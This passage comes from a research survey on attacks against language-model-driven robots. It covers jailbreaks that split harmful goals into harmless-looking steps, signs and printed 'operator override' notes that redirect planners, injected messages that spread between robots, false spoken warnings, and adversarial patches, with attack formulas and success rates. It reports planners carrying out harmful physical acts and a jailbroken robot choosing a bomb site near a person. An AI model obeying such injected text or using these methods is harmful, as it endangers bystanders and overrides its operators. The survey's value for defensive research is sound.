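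Averaged over three open models, the planners accepted 70% of the requests and produced a harmful, executable plan for 60%. With safety rules but without the attack's added words, the same models accepted about 30% and produced such plans for about 26%. The 60% figure is closer to what Liu and colleagues call P-ASR than to E-ASR, because it is based on whether the plan was judged likely to work, not on what a robot did.

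### Splitting a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps

A planner that recognises a harmful request may not recognise the harm in the individual movements that carry it out. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Blindfold, an attack that exploits this. The attacker observes the room beforehand and does the planning on their own computer, using an open model whose safety training they have bypassed.

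That model first breaks the harmful goal into simple steps. Ruining someone's phone might become picking it up, going to the oven and putting it down inside. The attacker then identifies the step that gives the goal away by removing each step in turn and scoring how harmful the rest still looks:

k = the step t for which F(π) − F(π without step t) is largest

Here π is the whole sequence and F is a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. Blindfold surrounds this step with harmless ones, such as putting an apple in the same place. Finally, a rule-based program checks that each step is possible. For example, a robot with one arm cannot pick up the apple while holding the phone, so the planner on the attacker's computer has to revise any sequence that requires it. The robot receives only the finished sequence, and the attacker gets one try.

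Huang and colleagues tested Blindfold in a simulated home with 187 harmful instructions. The planners also had a safety prompt that checked incoming instructions. More than 80% of the attacks got past the safeguards on each of eight language models. The paper's other measure, task success, covers only the attacks that got through, so multiplying the two figures gives the share of all attacks that produced the intended result. The last column shows this share for GPT-4o.

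| Version of the attack | Got past the safeguards | Carried out, of those | Carried out, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction unchanged | 27.4% | 26.4% | 7% |
| Without hiding the revealing step | 59.8% | 80.1% | 48% |
| Without checking that steps are possible | 88.4% | 41.9% | 37% |
| Complete attack | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72% |

Without the feasibility check, the attack got past the safeguards almost as often but achieved its aim only about half as often. Measuring only how often it got past the safeguards would have made the check look nearly useless. The results also vary more between models than the paper's summary suggests. Huang and colleagues report task success rates of 60.3% to 74.5% across the eight models, but their component test lists only 46.9% for one of them, Phi-4.

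In tests on a real robot arm with GPT-4o as planner, 18 of 20 attacks got past the safeguards, and the arm carried out 12 of them. The researchers used a toy in place of a person and gave the planner the objects' positions, which removed a common source of failure. The arm's built-in safe mode was on, but it limits speed, acceleration and joint angles, and an arm can clip someone's hair without exceeding those limits.

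In Blindfold, the attacker does most of the planning and the robot's planner mainly turns ready-made steps into commands, so the attack resembles remote control through speech. A planner that was better at judging individual words would not necessarily resist the attack, because it would need to predict the combined effect of the steps.

### Have newer planners become better at refusing?

Early results differ on how often planners refused harmful requests that were stated directly. Robey and colleagues' three systems complied with only 9 of 105, whereas the 20 models in POEX accepted around 90% on average. The system prompt explains part of the difference. In POEX, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted every harmful request when it had the standard instructions from an existing robot framework, which gave it the role of writing robot code. When it was told only to turn requests into actions, it accepted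 3.33%.

Newer models were not always safer. In the same POEX test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 54.67% of harmful requests, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accepted 73.33%. Adding safety rules reduced these rates to 7.33% and 22%, but the rules also made some planners much less useful. With the rules, GPT-4o accepted no harmful requests, but its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 96.67% to 14%.

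In tests, more recent models refused plainly harmful requests more often. In *RoboJailBench* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, rejected between 65% and 100% of harmful goals, depending on the model and the set of tests. But deliberate attacks still worked, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that RoboPAIR succeeded against the same Gemini model in 81.11% of attempts. Conceptual deception succeeded in 94.44%, even with a separate program checking the robot's plans.

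*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) used almost none of the attacker's tricks. It tested seven leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot: stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll, heating a can of compressed air, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a lithium power bank in water, and mixing bleach with ammonia. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied how the model took part.

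| What the model did, in text or simulation | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Answered a user who asked for instructions | 73% |
| Wrote a plan after being told it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote code that called the robot's functions | 25% |
| Saw camera images and directed the grippers | 19% |
| Did the same with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Saw camera images and set the joint angles | 19% |

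The third row is closest to the planners in the earlier studies. On the physical robot, six models directing the grippers refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its trials on the real robot, though it had refused every request in text.

The drop in refusals was partly due to models failing to recognise the danger. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll and described it as a bag-like object. But recognition failures cannot explain the whole drop. When the researchers supplied the same list of objects, the models refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 written plans but in none of the simulated trials with the grippers. In the 174 physical runs where a model complied with the request to heat the can, it never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion, although the same models named these hazards in text.

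One likely reason a language model carries out harmful instructions on a robot is that nobody asks it whether it should proceed. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, points out that a typical control loop repeatedly prompts the model only for the next movement. In his tests with GPT-6 Astra on a cheap robot arm, the model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in 4. When he showed the model the same images and asked before the first movement whether it would carry out the instruction, its answers would have stopped all 15 harmful trials and none of 15 harmless tasks.

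However, the gap may not affect every model. *SayDo* (2026) gave models the same task and information in chat and when controlling a simulated robot. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, carried out dangerous instructions far more often when they controlled the robot, usually after mentioning the hazard. Three closed models did not show this pattern, which conflicts with the results of Sun and colleagues. But they either gave in after a single reassurance or were too cautious about harmless tasks. Across the models, pushback overcame refusals about twice as often in the simulator as in chat.

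The two studies used different tasks and ways of controlling the robot, and Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each task, so the results may disagree because of the tests rather than the models. Four of Sun and colleagues' five tasks created a risk of accidents, and a careless user might request them without meaning harm. Newer models seem to recognise harmful wording more reliably, but there is little evidence that this has made robots consistently refuse harmful acts.

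### Has the attacker taken anything over?

Someone who is already allowed to command a robot does not obviously gain control by jailbreaking it. For example, an owner who wants to block a fire exit with a robot dog can steer it there manually. The RoboPAIR researchers operated the Go2 through its own app, and they acknowledge that their attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access. The University of Pennsylvania's announcement of RoboPAIR, by Wojcik (2024), *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, nevertheless says that such robots can easily be hacked.

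Jailbreaking a robot gives its owner no new access, but the robot can then help plan harm, which a remote control can't do. When Robey and colleagues asked the jailbroken Jackal where a bomb would do the most damage, it inspected the room and chose a spot near a person, and it suggested using ordinary furniture as weapons. Jailbreaking also removes a protection for other people, which the manufacturer or an employer may have added deliberately. The owner already controlled the robot, so this is misuse, and calling it a takeover hides who is responsible.

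The case is different for a bystander. A shop may let customers ask its robot for directions but not let them send it into a storeroom or make it strike someone. A customer who talks it into either gains control that nobody gave them. Huang and colleagues have this situation in mind when they describe robots in factories and shopping centres that accept orders from anyone. In BadRobot, Zhang and colleagues are less clear on this point. They assume an attacker who speaks to the robot like any other user, but write in their ethics statement that the attacks need expert-level physical access.

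Much of the bystander's power comes from the fact that the robot takes orders from strangers. The shop could lose its robot to someone who asks it to leave the building, without any jailbreak. Training the planner to refuse harmful requests would not address this, because the request sounds harmless. The robot would need to check who is speaking and what that person is allowed to ask for.

A thief who steals the password to an owner's account gains the owner's control over the robot, possibly from another country. They could have the robot unlock a door or show them the bedroom without a jailbreak, because the owner might reasonably ask for either. They would need a jailbreak only for acts that the planner would also refuse to perform for the owner. The tests of RoboPAIR, BadRobot, POEX and Blindfold did not involve stolen accounts, so their success rates don't measure how often such a theft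 would succeed.

The Go2 results suggest that an attacker without permission could come close to commanding the robot dog, since it carried out seven kinds of harmful act. But the researchers tested each act in separate trials, often with a request prepared in advance. They did not show that a stranger could keep a jailbroken robot obeying a long series of new orders.

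## Can words placed in a robot's surroundings redirect it?

A robot set to ignore strangers' orders still has to look at what strangers leave around it. If its planner can read, an attacker can put words into the model by leaving a note where the camera will see it, and doesn't have to be there when the robot arrives. The words don't have to ask for anything harmful. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that is taking medicine to one nurses' station when it reads a notice redirecting all deliveries to another. Every movement of the diverted trip would be safe, so neither refusal training nor a collision check would be likely to stop it.

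### Why a sign can act as an instruction

A vision-language model processes the camera image and the user's request together. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write this as

y = f_L( f_V(I), f_T(p) )

Here p is the written prompt and I is the camera image. The functions f_T and f_V convert them into a common form, and the language model f_L produces the output text y. The formula does not give p priority over I. Developers can train a model to tend to put the user's request first, but the software does not enforce this.

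Engineers can't simply make the robot ignore all text, because many signs are meant to change what it does. A household robot should respect a note saying that the washing machine is broken. Burbano and colleagues mention road workers who use signs to direct traffic, including self-driving cars. A genuine note and an attacker's note may have identical wording, and the model cannot detect who placed them.

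Text can also redirect a robot without giving it an order. For example, a drone may land on a dangerous roof because its model relies on a sign that falsely describes the roof as safe. Telling the model to disregard orders in the scene would not obviously prevent this, since the sign contains no order.

### How CHAI searches for a sign that works

CHAI, short for command hijacking against embodied AI, is a method for designing such signs automatically. Burbano and colleagues call the attacker black-box, but the attacker knows the robot's task and system prompt and can test signs on the same model beforehand. This attacker would count as gray-box under the looser definitions of that term.

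The attacker has pictures of the general scene but does not know exactly what the robot's camera will see. The search therefore looks for one sign π that works in as many pictures as possible:

maximise Σᵢ [ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

- Iᵢ is one of the attacker's pictures, and g draws the sign into it.
- f is the target model, which receives the robot's usual prompt p.
- yᵢ is the output the attacker wants for that picture.
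- The square bracket counts 1 for each picture where the two match.

The search has two stages. The first produces a short list of phrases using a loop much like that of PAIR, the chatbot attack that RoboPAIR is based on. Here, though, a program draws each proposed phrase on a plain, high-contrast sign in every picture before the target model responds.

The second stage chooses the phrase and the colours together. With ten phrases and free choice of background and letter colour, there are about 2.8 quadrillion possible signs, too many to try them all. The program samples some at random, keeps those that changed the model's output in the most pictures, and samples more heavily from similar ones. This procedure, called the cross-entropy method, needs only the model's outputs.

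CHAI's formula also lets the search vary the sign's font, size, rotation and position. But in their experiments, Burbano and colleagues searched only over wording and colour, to limit the number of queries, and marked by hand where the sign could go. Their results therefore don't show how much an attacker would gain by also choosing the size and position.

### What CHAI's success rates measure

Burbano and colleagues tested CHAI on four tasks. The table gives their results for GPT-4o.

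| Task | What counted as success | Without a sign | Pictures used in the search | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial tracking with CloudTrack | The model identifies the attacker's car as the police car it is looking for | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Driving with DriveLM | The model outputs the manoeuvre the attacker chose | 6.2% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Emergency drone landing | The model chooses the crowded roof over the empty one | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
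| Small robotic vehicle | The model tells the vehicle to proceed towards an obstacle | 4.3% | not reported | 87.8% with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5% with it alongside |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 95.5% for aerial tracking, but the highest figure in its results is 92.5%, for the open model InternVL. However, InternVL was usually harder to deceive. On new pictures, the signs worked on it 51% to 67% of the time, and it made the attacker's preferred choice in 15% to 33% of cases without a sign.

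No car or drone moved in the first three tasks. CloudTrack uses one model to find cars in a drone's view and a vision-language model to check which of them matches a description. The researchers tested it on simulated street scenes. In DriveLM, a model answers a series of questions about six camera views and then gives a driving decision. For that test, the researchers digitally added signs to photographs of real streets.

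The test with the small robotic vehicle used a real camera and a printed sign. Burbano and colleagues define success as the vehicle moving forward and hitting another vehicle parked in front of it. But they describe the test as taking photographs in different positions and light and scoring the model's answers, so the figures of "at least 87%" are best read as the share of photographs that produced the wrong command, not as a collision rate. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, followed by a statement that the sign was a reason to think moving was safe.

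In a fifth experiment, the model's decision controlled the movement of a simulated drone, which had to land on either a clear roof or one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. When the researchers put a sign on the other roof labelling it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. This is redirection, but only in simulation. The results for the other tasks show that an attacker can make a model output a decision that would redirect a robot. None of the experiments achieved command, which would require the robot to obey a series of different signs. Burbano and colleagues did not test this, though an attacker could attempt it with an electronic display.

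### Why the same words can fail

A sign with an order on it does not always redirect a robot. In one example, DriveLM correctly kept a car stationary at a crossing despite an attacker's sign with an order to go ahead. After a slight change to the sign's colours, with the same wording, the model directed the car to proceed.

Wording usually mattered more than colour. For drone landing with GPT-4o, optimising the colours of a poorly chosen phrase gave 6.3%, using phrases from the list in plain colours gave 25.5%, and optimising both gave 72.8%. For aerial tracking, good phrases in plain colours reached 86.5%, and optimising the colours added only about five points.

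The plain signs were typically black and white, which should be easy to read, so poor legibility probably doesn't explain the failures. Burbano and colleagues do not identify another cause. The landing result may exaggerate the effect of colour, because the test with plain colours used every phrase on the list, while the complete search could pick the best one. GPT-4o can also give different answers to the same question, so a single pair of pictures is weak evidence.

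A sign can also fail because the attacker designed it for the wrong view. When Burbano and colleagues optimised a separate sign for each landing picture, success rose to 84.4% on those pictures but fell to 48.4% on new ones. Success with a sign designed for many pictures at once dropped by only about one point. An attacker who cannot predict the drone's approach is therefore better off with the sign designed for many pictures, even though it does slightly worse on any single view.

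The signs still worked well in simulated rain. Example signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed DriveLM's decision, so an attacker could choose a language that people nearby are unlikely to read.

### Text that has to work from a moving camera

CHAI's experiments left open where to put the text. Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, describe PI3D, a method that keeps the text fixed and searches for a good place to put the object carrying it, such as a whiteboard or a poster. A placement Θ has six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. The method scores each placement as

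J = Y − 0.3 V

Y is 1 if the model does what the text says and 0 if it does not. V runs from 0 for an object that looks natural in its place to 1 for one that looks absurd, such as a whiteboard floating in mid-air. A successful placement that looks absurd still scores 0.7, while a failed one scores at most 0 however natural it looks, so V affects the ranking only among placements with the same effect. A vision-language model proposes four placements at a time. To save queries, the program estimates the score of any placement that closely resembles one it has already tried.

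Li and Chen tested the placements in a virtual office, home and suburban street, with a camera that either followed straight lines like a patrolling robot or wandered like a person. Success rates averaged 58% to 67%, depending on the models and the route. The rates were 29% to 54% with a single placement suggested by the model and no search.

Unlike CHAI, which sums over many pictures, the formula scores a placement from one camera image, so a placement can score well even if the text fails from other positions. Li and Chen suggest that the placements still worked during movement because the search tended to choose walls and signposts, which stay in view from many angles. In a physical test, a person put up real objects following the model's written directions, and the text worked in 52% to 56% of the images, which included artificially blurred, darkened and cropped copies of the originals.

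An attack in PI3D counted as successful if the model misdescribed its surroundings, for example by calling a street a library. It did not count if the model mentioned the sign but described the street correctly. No robot acted on any description, so the experiments do not establish any of the four degrees of control. They do make redirection more plausible for a robot whose planner relies on such descriptions, because the signs worked from more than one spot, which matters against a robot that moves.

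### Printed notes in front of a robot arm

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) tested whether printed notes could change the plan for a simple sorting job. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. The researchers photographed a real table under a robot arm, with one of 20 notes lying below the baskets. They gave each photograph and a request to three models, which had to name an item and a basket for it. An attack succeeded if both answers matched what the note was meant to produce.

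The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A control note reading "Have a nice day!" never had this effect. These averages depend heavily on which notes the researchers included, whereas an attacker would choose the most effective one.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a basket as the place for items | 0% | 0% | 0% |
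| States a new sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Claims to come from the system, an operator or a safety procedure | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradicts the request | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |

The ranges cover three ways of phrasing the request. Two simply told the robot to put a fruit in the blue basket, and notes with a new sorting rule never worked against those. The third spelled out the sorting rule, and some of the new rules worked against it. The more detailed request made the planners easier to mislead, possibly because it gave the note a rule to replace.

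The most effective note overall posed as an operator's override and succeeded in 80% of trials across the three models. But the 10 trials with each photograph and request were not independent tests, because the researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. Each model's 1,800 attack trials are therefore closer to 180 separate cases.

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation referred to the note. Samarakoon and colleagues describe this as conscious compliance. The explanations show that the models had read the note, but they are weaker evidence of why the models complied. The required answer format put the item and the basket before the explanation, so the model could have been justifying a choice it had already written down.

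Qwen's explanations openly rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks, or roughly 345 trials, compared with 90 trials in which it complied. These figures, from Samarakoon and colleagues, contradict their claim that Qwen complied whenever it mentioned a note. They also attribute Qwen's low compliance rate mainly to its overlooking the notes. Most of the other failures did come with explanations that left the note out, so a larger or more prominent note might work better on Qwen.

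The researchers also added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to ignore any text in the scene. The attack's success rate fell to 0.3% with Gemini but only to 6.7% with GPT-4o. When the request spelled out the sorting rule, two notes still worked on GPT-4o every time. One claimed that the blue basket was out of use, which reads as a statement about the equipment rather than an instruction.

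The arm never moved during the tests, so its ability to pick up the fruit didn't affect the results. If it had carried out these plans, most of the successful attacks would have redirected it. A note that only forbids the correct basket gives the attacker less control, because the model then chooses where the fruit goes.

### Can one robot's false instruction reach another?

Some systems use a single language model to control several robots. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested one in a simulated kitchen, where GPT-4o-mini chose the actions of up to three robots. They compared direct injection, which added a false instruction to the robots' task, with indirect injection, which added it to one robot's list of observations, as though the robot had read it on a sign. The simulated cameras did not have to read the instruction, so the results leave out the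 effects of blur, distance and bad light.

One attack was meant to make the robots break a mug and an egg. Another was meant to make them put a knife in the microwave and close the door, which took four steps in order. The simulator recorded how many of the steps were completed, so a 50% success rate on the first goal usually means that the robots broke one of the two objects, not that half the attempts fully succeeded.

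A blunt order to break the objects worked better as a direct injection (50%) than as an indirect one (20%). The gap disappeared when the message was worded as a system override, a claim that the objects were contaminated, or a command in the robot's own format. Averaged over those three versions, a single robot completed 57% of the breaking steps after direct injection and 63% after indirect injection, so a false sign worked about as well as a false task for this simple act. On the four-step knife task, the averages were 45% for direct injection and 15% for indirect injection, which means a false sign got the robot through less than one step on average.

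Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the system's design. They say a direct injection reaches the part that divides the task into subtasks, while an injected observation reaches only the part that chooses the next action. But in a later experiment, they found that the part that divides the task had also read the injected observations and created subtasks from them, so this can't be the whole explanation.

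To test whether an instruction could spread between robots, the researchers added the contamination message to the observations of only one of two robots, Alice and Bob. Bob performed at least one of the attacker's actions in all five runs when the message was in Alice's observations, but Alice never did when it was in Bob's. In groups of three, an instruction given to the first robot affected each of the others in three of five runs, while one given to the last robot affected neither of the others.

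The model received all the robots' observations in one prompt and wrote all their actions in one reply, so Alice's observations could influence Bob's actions without the instruction spreading from robot to robot like a computer worm. Nagaraja and colleagues think the effect ran only from Alice to Bob because the model had already chosen Alice's action before it reached Bob's observations. This is doubtful, since a language model receives the whole prompt before it writes any of its reply. Another of their results suggests that the model tended to assign the attacker's actions to the second robot. Even when both robots had received the message, Bob performed three times as many of these actions as Alice.

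The attack could be hard to notice. In 13 of the 30 injection runs with two or three robots, the team completed both its real task and the attacker's goal. A supervisor who checked only that the food had reached the fridge would have found nothing wrong in those runs. When the attacker's message was in Alice's observations, Alice mostly kept working normally while Bob broke things, so an investigation might start with Bob even though the message came in through Alice.

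Nagaraja and colleagues then gave each robot its own call to the model, containing only that robot's observations. Bob performed none of the attacker's actions in five runs, whereas he had performed them in eight of ten runs with a shared call, across two rounds of testing. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. However, Alice still obeyed the message in her own observations, and the robots still shared a memory. A message written for this setup entered that memory in all five runs and, in one of them, led Bob to break an object after he had finished his real task.

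All of this redirection took place in a simulator, with one fairly small model and a message fixed in advance. Affecting several robots does not show that the attacker can command them, because nobody tested whether the team would accept a second and third order.

### Speech the robot overhears

Speech can carry an injected instruction just as a sign can. The robot's speech recogniser converts what the microphone picks up into text, which can reach the planner whether or not the speaker was addressing the robot. *RIPA* (2026) compares visible text and speech with forged LiDAR readings, which the robot's software converts into a written description of its surroundings. A filter checks the visible text and speech for suspicious content, but the description goes straight into the system prompt. To forge the readings, an attacker needs access to the robot's internal messages, which someone with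 only a sign or a loudspeaker does not have.

*RIPA* counts an attack as successful only if a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, drives to the attacker's zone instead of the one in its instructions. This test of redirection is stricter than scoring the model's answer to a photograph.

An attacker who only wants to stop the robot can use a much simpler message. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short false warnings into the transcript of what a simulated home robot had heard. Some told the robot to stop, and others reported a danger such as an overheating motor. Unlike a jailbreak, this attack exploits a response that the owner wants the robot to have. The table shows how often four models stopped the robot in response to the most effective warnings.

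| What the robot heard | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same warning three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different warnings | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

Repeating a warning helped little and often made it less effective, while adding different warnings helped with every model. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat separate warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, as a careful person might. A simpler explanation is that three different phrases are more likely to include one that a particular model responds to strongly. They tested this by comparing three phrases of the same kind with a mixture of orders to stop and reports of danger. The mixture did somewhat better (45.3% against 37.6%), which supports their explanation but does not rule out the simpler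 one.

The models were better at dismissing warnings they could check. Across all the tests, including those with defences, a report of spilled liquid stopped the robot 2.4% of the time and a report of an overheating motor 10.9%. A camera image can show that the floor is dry, but these models had no temperature reading from the motor.

Safety training does not seem to be the main reason false warnings work. When Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen with much of that training removed, false warnings stopped it about as often as they stopped the original (14.5% of the time versus 13.8%). The modified version also disrupted its own work far more often than the original when there was no attack.

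Each of the six defensive prompts tested made the robot worse at something else. One told the models to treat everything they heard as unreliable. Against the five strongest false warnings, it reduced the average rate of stops from 67.6% to 11.7%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen rarely stopped under this prompt, but in 88% of attacks it used its turn to acknowledge the warning instead of continuing the task. An attacker who repeated the warnings could therefore delay its work almost as effectively as by making it stop.

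Telling the model who was speaking gave mixed results. The prompt labeled the operator's speech as verified and the attacker's as from an unknown speaker. This cut the rate of stops from 11.8% to 4.9% with InternVL, but the rates for Gemini and Qwen rose slightly. A label is just more text in the prompt, and the model may not give it the weight the engineer intended.

All these results show disruption of a simulated controller that received perfect transcripts. Earlier researchers had sent voice assistants commands by ultrasound, which people cannot hear, but Steinberg and Gal did not play any sounds to a robot. They acknowledge that someone close enough to use a loudspeaker could also unplug the robot or stand in its way. An attacker who broke into an online speech-recognition service would have more to gain, since a false warning added there could halt many robots at once.

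## Can a printed image or an altered object take over a learned policy?

A planner that obeys a false sign has read it correctly but should not have followed it. A learned policy converts camera images directly into movement, so an image with no meaning can also make it fail. An attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects that movement can design a pattern that pushes a robot arm off course or, in principle, makes it do something the attacker has chosen. Researchers have repeatedly made robots fail this way, including real ones, but there is much less evidence that an attacker can choose what the robot does instead.

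### How a VLA model outputs movement

OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at each step. Three set how far the gripper moves along each axis, three set how far it turns, and the last opens or closes it. The model is built on a language model, which can only pick tokens (normally words or parts of words) from a fixed list. Its developers therefore divided the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token.

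Suppose one step can move the gripper up to 5 cm to the left or right. Each bin is then about 0.4 mm wide. With the bins numbered from 0 at the far left to 255 at the far right, a movement of 1 cm to the right falls in bin 153. If an attacker shifts the output to bin 154, the gripper moves 0.4 mm too far, which nobody would notice. Shifting it to bin 0 instead sends the gripper 5 cm to the left, 6 cm from where it should be, and it misses the cup.

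Small errors could add up, since each movement starts where the last one ended. An error of one bin in the same direction at every step would put the gripper almost 9 cm off course after 220 steps. But the camera shows the gripper drifting, so the model can correct it. A standard attack on an image classifier counts any wrong label as a success, even an adjacent bin, so its success rate is a poor guide to how far the arm will stray.

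Other VLA models, including π0, use flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into a chunk of movements. The model repeats this update K times:

A_new = A + (1/K) · v(A, o)

A is the unfinished chunk, o is everything the robot observes, and v is the model's estimate of how the numbers should change. For example, one number might start at −0.4 when the correct movement is 0.2. If v is 0.6 throughout and K is 10, each update adds 0.06, and the number reaches 0.2 after the tenth update. An attacker has to distort v because there are no bins to shift.

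### Three ways to calculate a patch

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, proposed three objectives for attacking models like OpenVLA. For each, the attacker adjusts the patch to minimize a quantity L, averaged over many images and, as with the road signs, over varied views.

The first, called UADA, pushes each movement towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value:

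L = Σᵢ (sᵢ − eᵢ)², where sᵢ = Σ_b pᵢ(b) · b/256

- pᵢ(b) is the probability that the model gives to bin b for movement i.
- sᵢ is the average bin, weighted by those probabilities and scaled to run from 0 to 1.
- eᵢ is the farther end of the range, on the same scale.

The attacker uses the average because it changes smoothly as the pixels change, whereas the model's top choice jumps from one bin to another. In the example above, the correct bin is 153, so the patch pushes towards bin 0 and the gripper goes left. If the correct movement had been 1 cm to the left, the patch would have pushed the gripper right. The attack is untargeted because it causes a large error in a direction the attacker doesn't choose.

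The second objective, UPA, is also untargeted. It treats the three position numbers as an arrow in space, with v for the correct arrow and v′ for the one the model outputs when the patch is in view:

L = α · cos(v′, v) + β / ‖v′ − v‖

The cosine is lowest when the two arrows point in opposite directions, and the second term shrinks as they move apart. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.8 and β to 0.2, so direction had more weight than distance.

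The third, TMA, is targeted. The attacker picks a bin tᵢ for each movement and makes the model as confident as possible in that choice:

L = −Σᵢ log pᵢ(tᵢ)

### Failure rates in simulation and on a real arm

Wang and colleagues tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They computed some patches from simulated images and others from recordings of real robots. They label the second kind "physical" in their tables, but they tested both kinds in the simulator. The figures below are for attacks on the three position numbers.

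| What the camera saw | Tasks failed, patch computed from simulated images | Tasks failed, patch computed from real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Standard classifier attack | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| TMA, with all three numbers set to zero | 100% | 86.6% |

With simulated images, the standard attack already made nearly every task fail, so the size of the errors is a better measure of whether UADA improves on it. When the attacks targeted a single axis, the average error was 14.1% of the largest possible error for the standard attack and 21.0% for UADA. For the 1 cm movement described earlier, those errors would be about 8 mm and 13 mm. UADA caused more failures than the standard attack only when the patches were computed from real recordings.

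UADA and UPA can show only disruption. TMA could show redirection, but in the main tests its target was zero, which keeps the gripper from moving along an axis. Wang and colleagues also tried other targets on one axis, such as full speed in one direction. On average, the model's output came within 0.05 to 0.13 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. But with the two full-speed targets, the robot still completed its task in 22% and 26% of runs. An arm that moved sideways at full speed on every step could hardly put a bowl on a plate, so the patch probably had much less control over a whole run than these averages suggest.

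A failure rate can also understate an attacker's control. When TMA was used to hold one of the gripper's rotations at zero, the robot failed only 37.4% of the tasks in one of LIBERO's four sets. Wang and colleagues explain that picking up a bowl doesn't require that rotation. The attacker may have controlled the rotation perfectly without affecting the result.

A printed UADA patch caused a real Universal Robots arm to fail in 43% of trials. The researchers used only tasks that the arm could normally complete, so other causes probably account for few of these failures. They describe erratic movements that could endanger people nearby, but the attacker did not choose those movements, so this was also disruption rather than control.

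### Patches for models the attacker does not have

These patches worked on several versions of OpenVLA, which share a design. They had less effect on LLaRA, a different VLA model. The best patch at each of four difficulty levels raised LLaRA's failure rate by 6 to 15 percentage points, for example from 11.9% to 27.2%. An attacker who doesn't know which model a robot uses would therefore get much weaker results.

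*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes UPA-RFAS, a method meant to remove this limit. It targets the visual encoder's output instead of one model's actions, because different models may encode images in similar ways. It also makes the instruction's words direct the model's attention to the patch instead of the objects they name. The attack is untargeted, so it is meant to disrupt the robot's behavior. The paper reports that a single patch worked across models, tasks and viewpoints, including in physical tests.

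*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later tested UPA-RFAS on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens, with less favourable results. The robot failed 26.0% of its tasks with the patch, 20.8% with a harmless picture in the same place, and 14.5% with neither. More than half of the patch's apparent effect therefore came from having any picture there at all. The paper presents a rival attack, so its test may not show UPA-RFAS at its best, but the harmless picture provides a control that most of these studies lack.

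Their own attack, DURA, doesn't rely on transfer between models. It has a black-box version that repeatedly queries the target model. It also produces patches that look like ordinary pictures, whereas earlier ones looked like coloured noise. DURA starts with a normal picture, partly covers it with random noise, and uses an image-generating model to restore it. At each stage, the attacker nudges the result towards a picture that produces a chosen action:

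z_new = D(z) − s · g

Here z is the image generator's compressed version of the picture, and D is one stage of restoration. Moving in the direction g would take the robot's output further from the chosen action, so the attacker subtracts g, and s sets the size of the change. A white-box attacker can calculate g, while a black-box attacker estimates it by trying 2,048 random variations of the picture and seeing which ones bring the output closer to the chosen action.

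The default of 100 nudges requires more than 200,000 variations, too many to print and test in front of a shop's robot. So the attacker needs a way to feed images to the model and read the actions it returns, for example through an online service or on their own robot.

With that access, DURA patches made OpenVLA fail 86.0% of simulated tasks, or 79.3% when the researchers computed the patches from real recordings. With the harmless picture, it failed 39.5%. π0-FAST failed every task. Han and colleagues count these failures as successful attacks, even though their stated aim was to make the robot perform a chosen action.

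They also measured directly how often OpenVLA output the chosen action. It did so in 82.0% of steps with white-box patches, 67.3% with black-box patches and 25.0% without a patch. The chosen behaviour in this test appears to have been standing still, so the attack counts as disruption even though it targeted a specific action. The comparison leaves out the harmless picture, so it cannot establish how much of the increase came from the patch's design.

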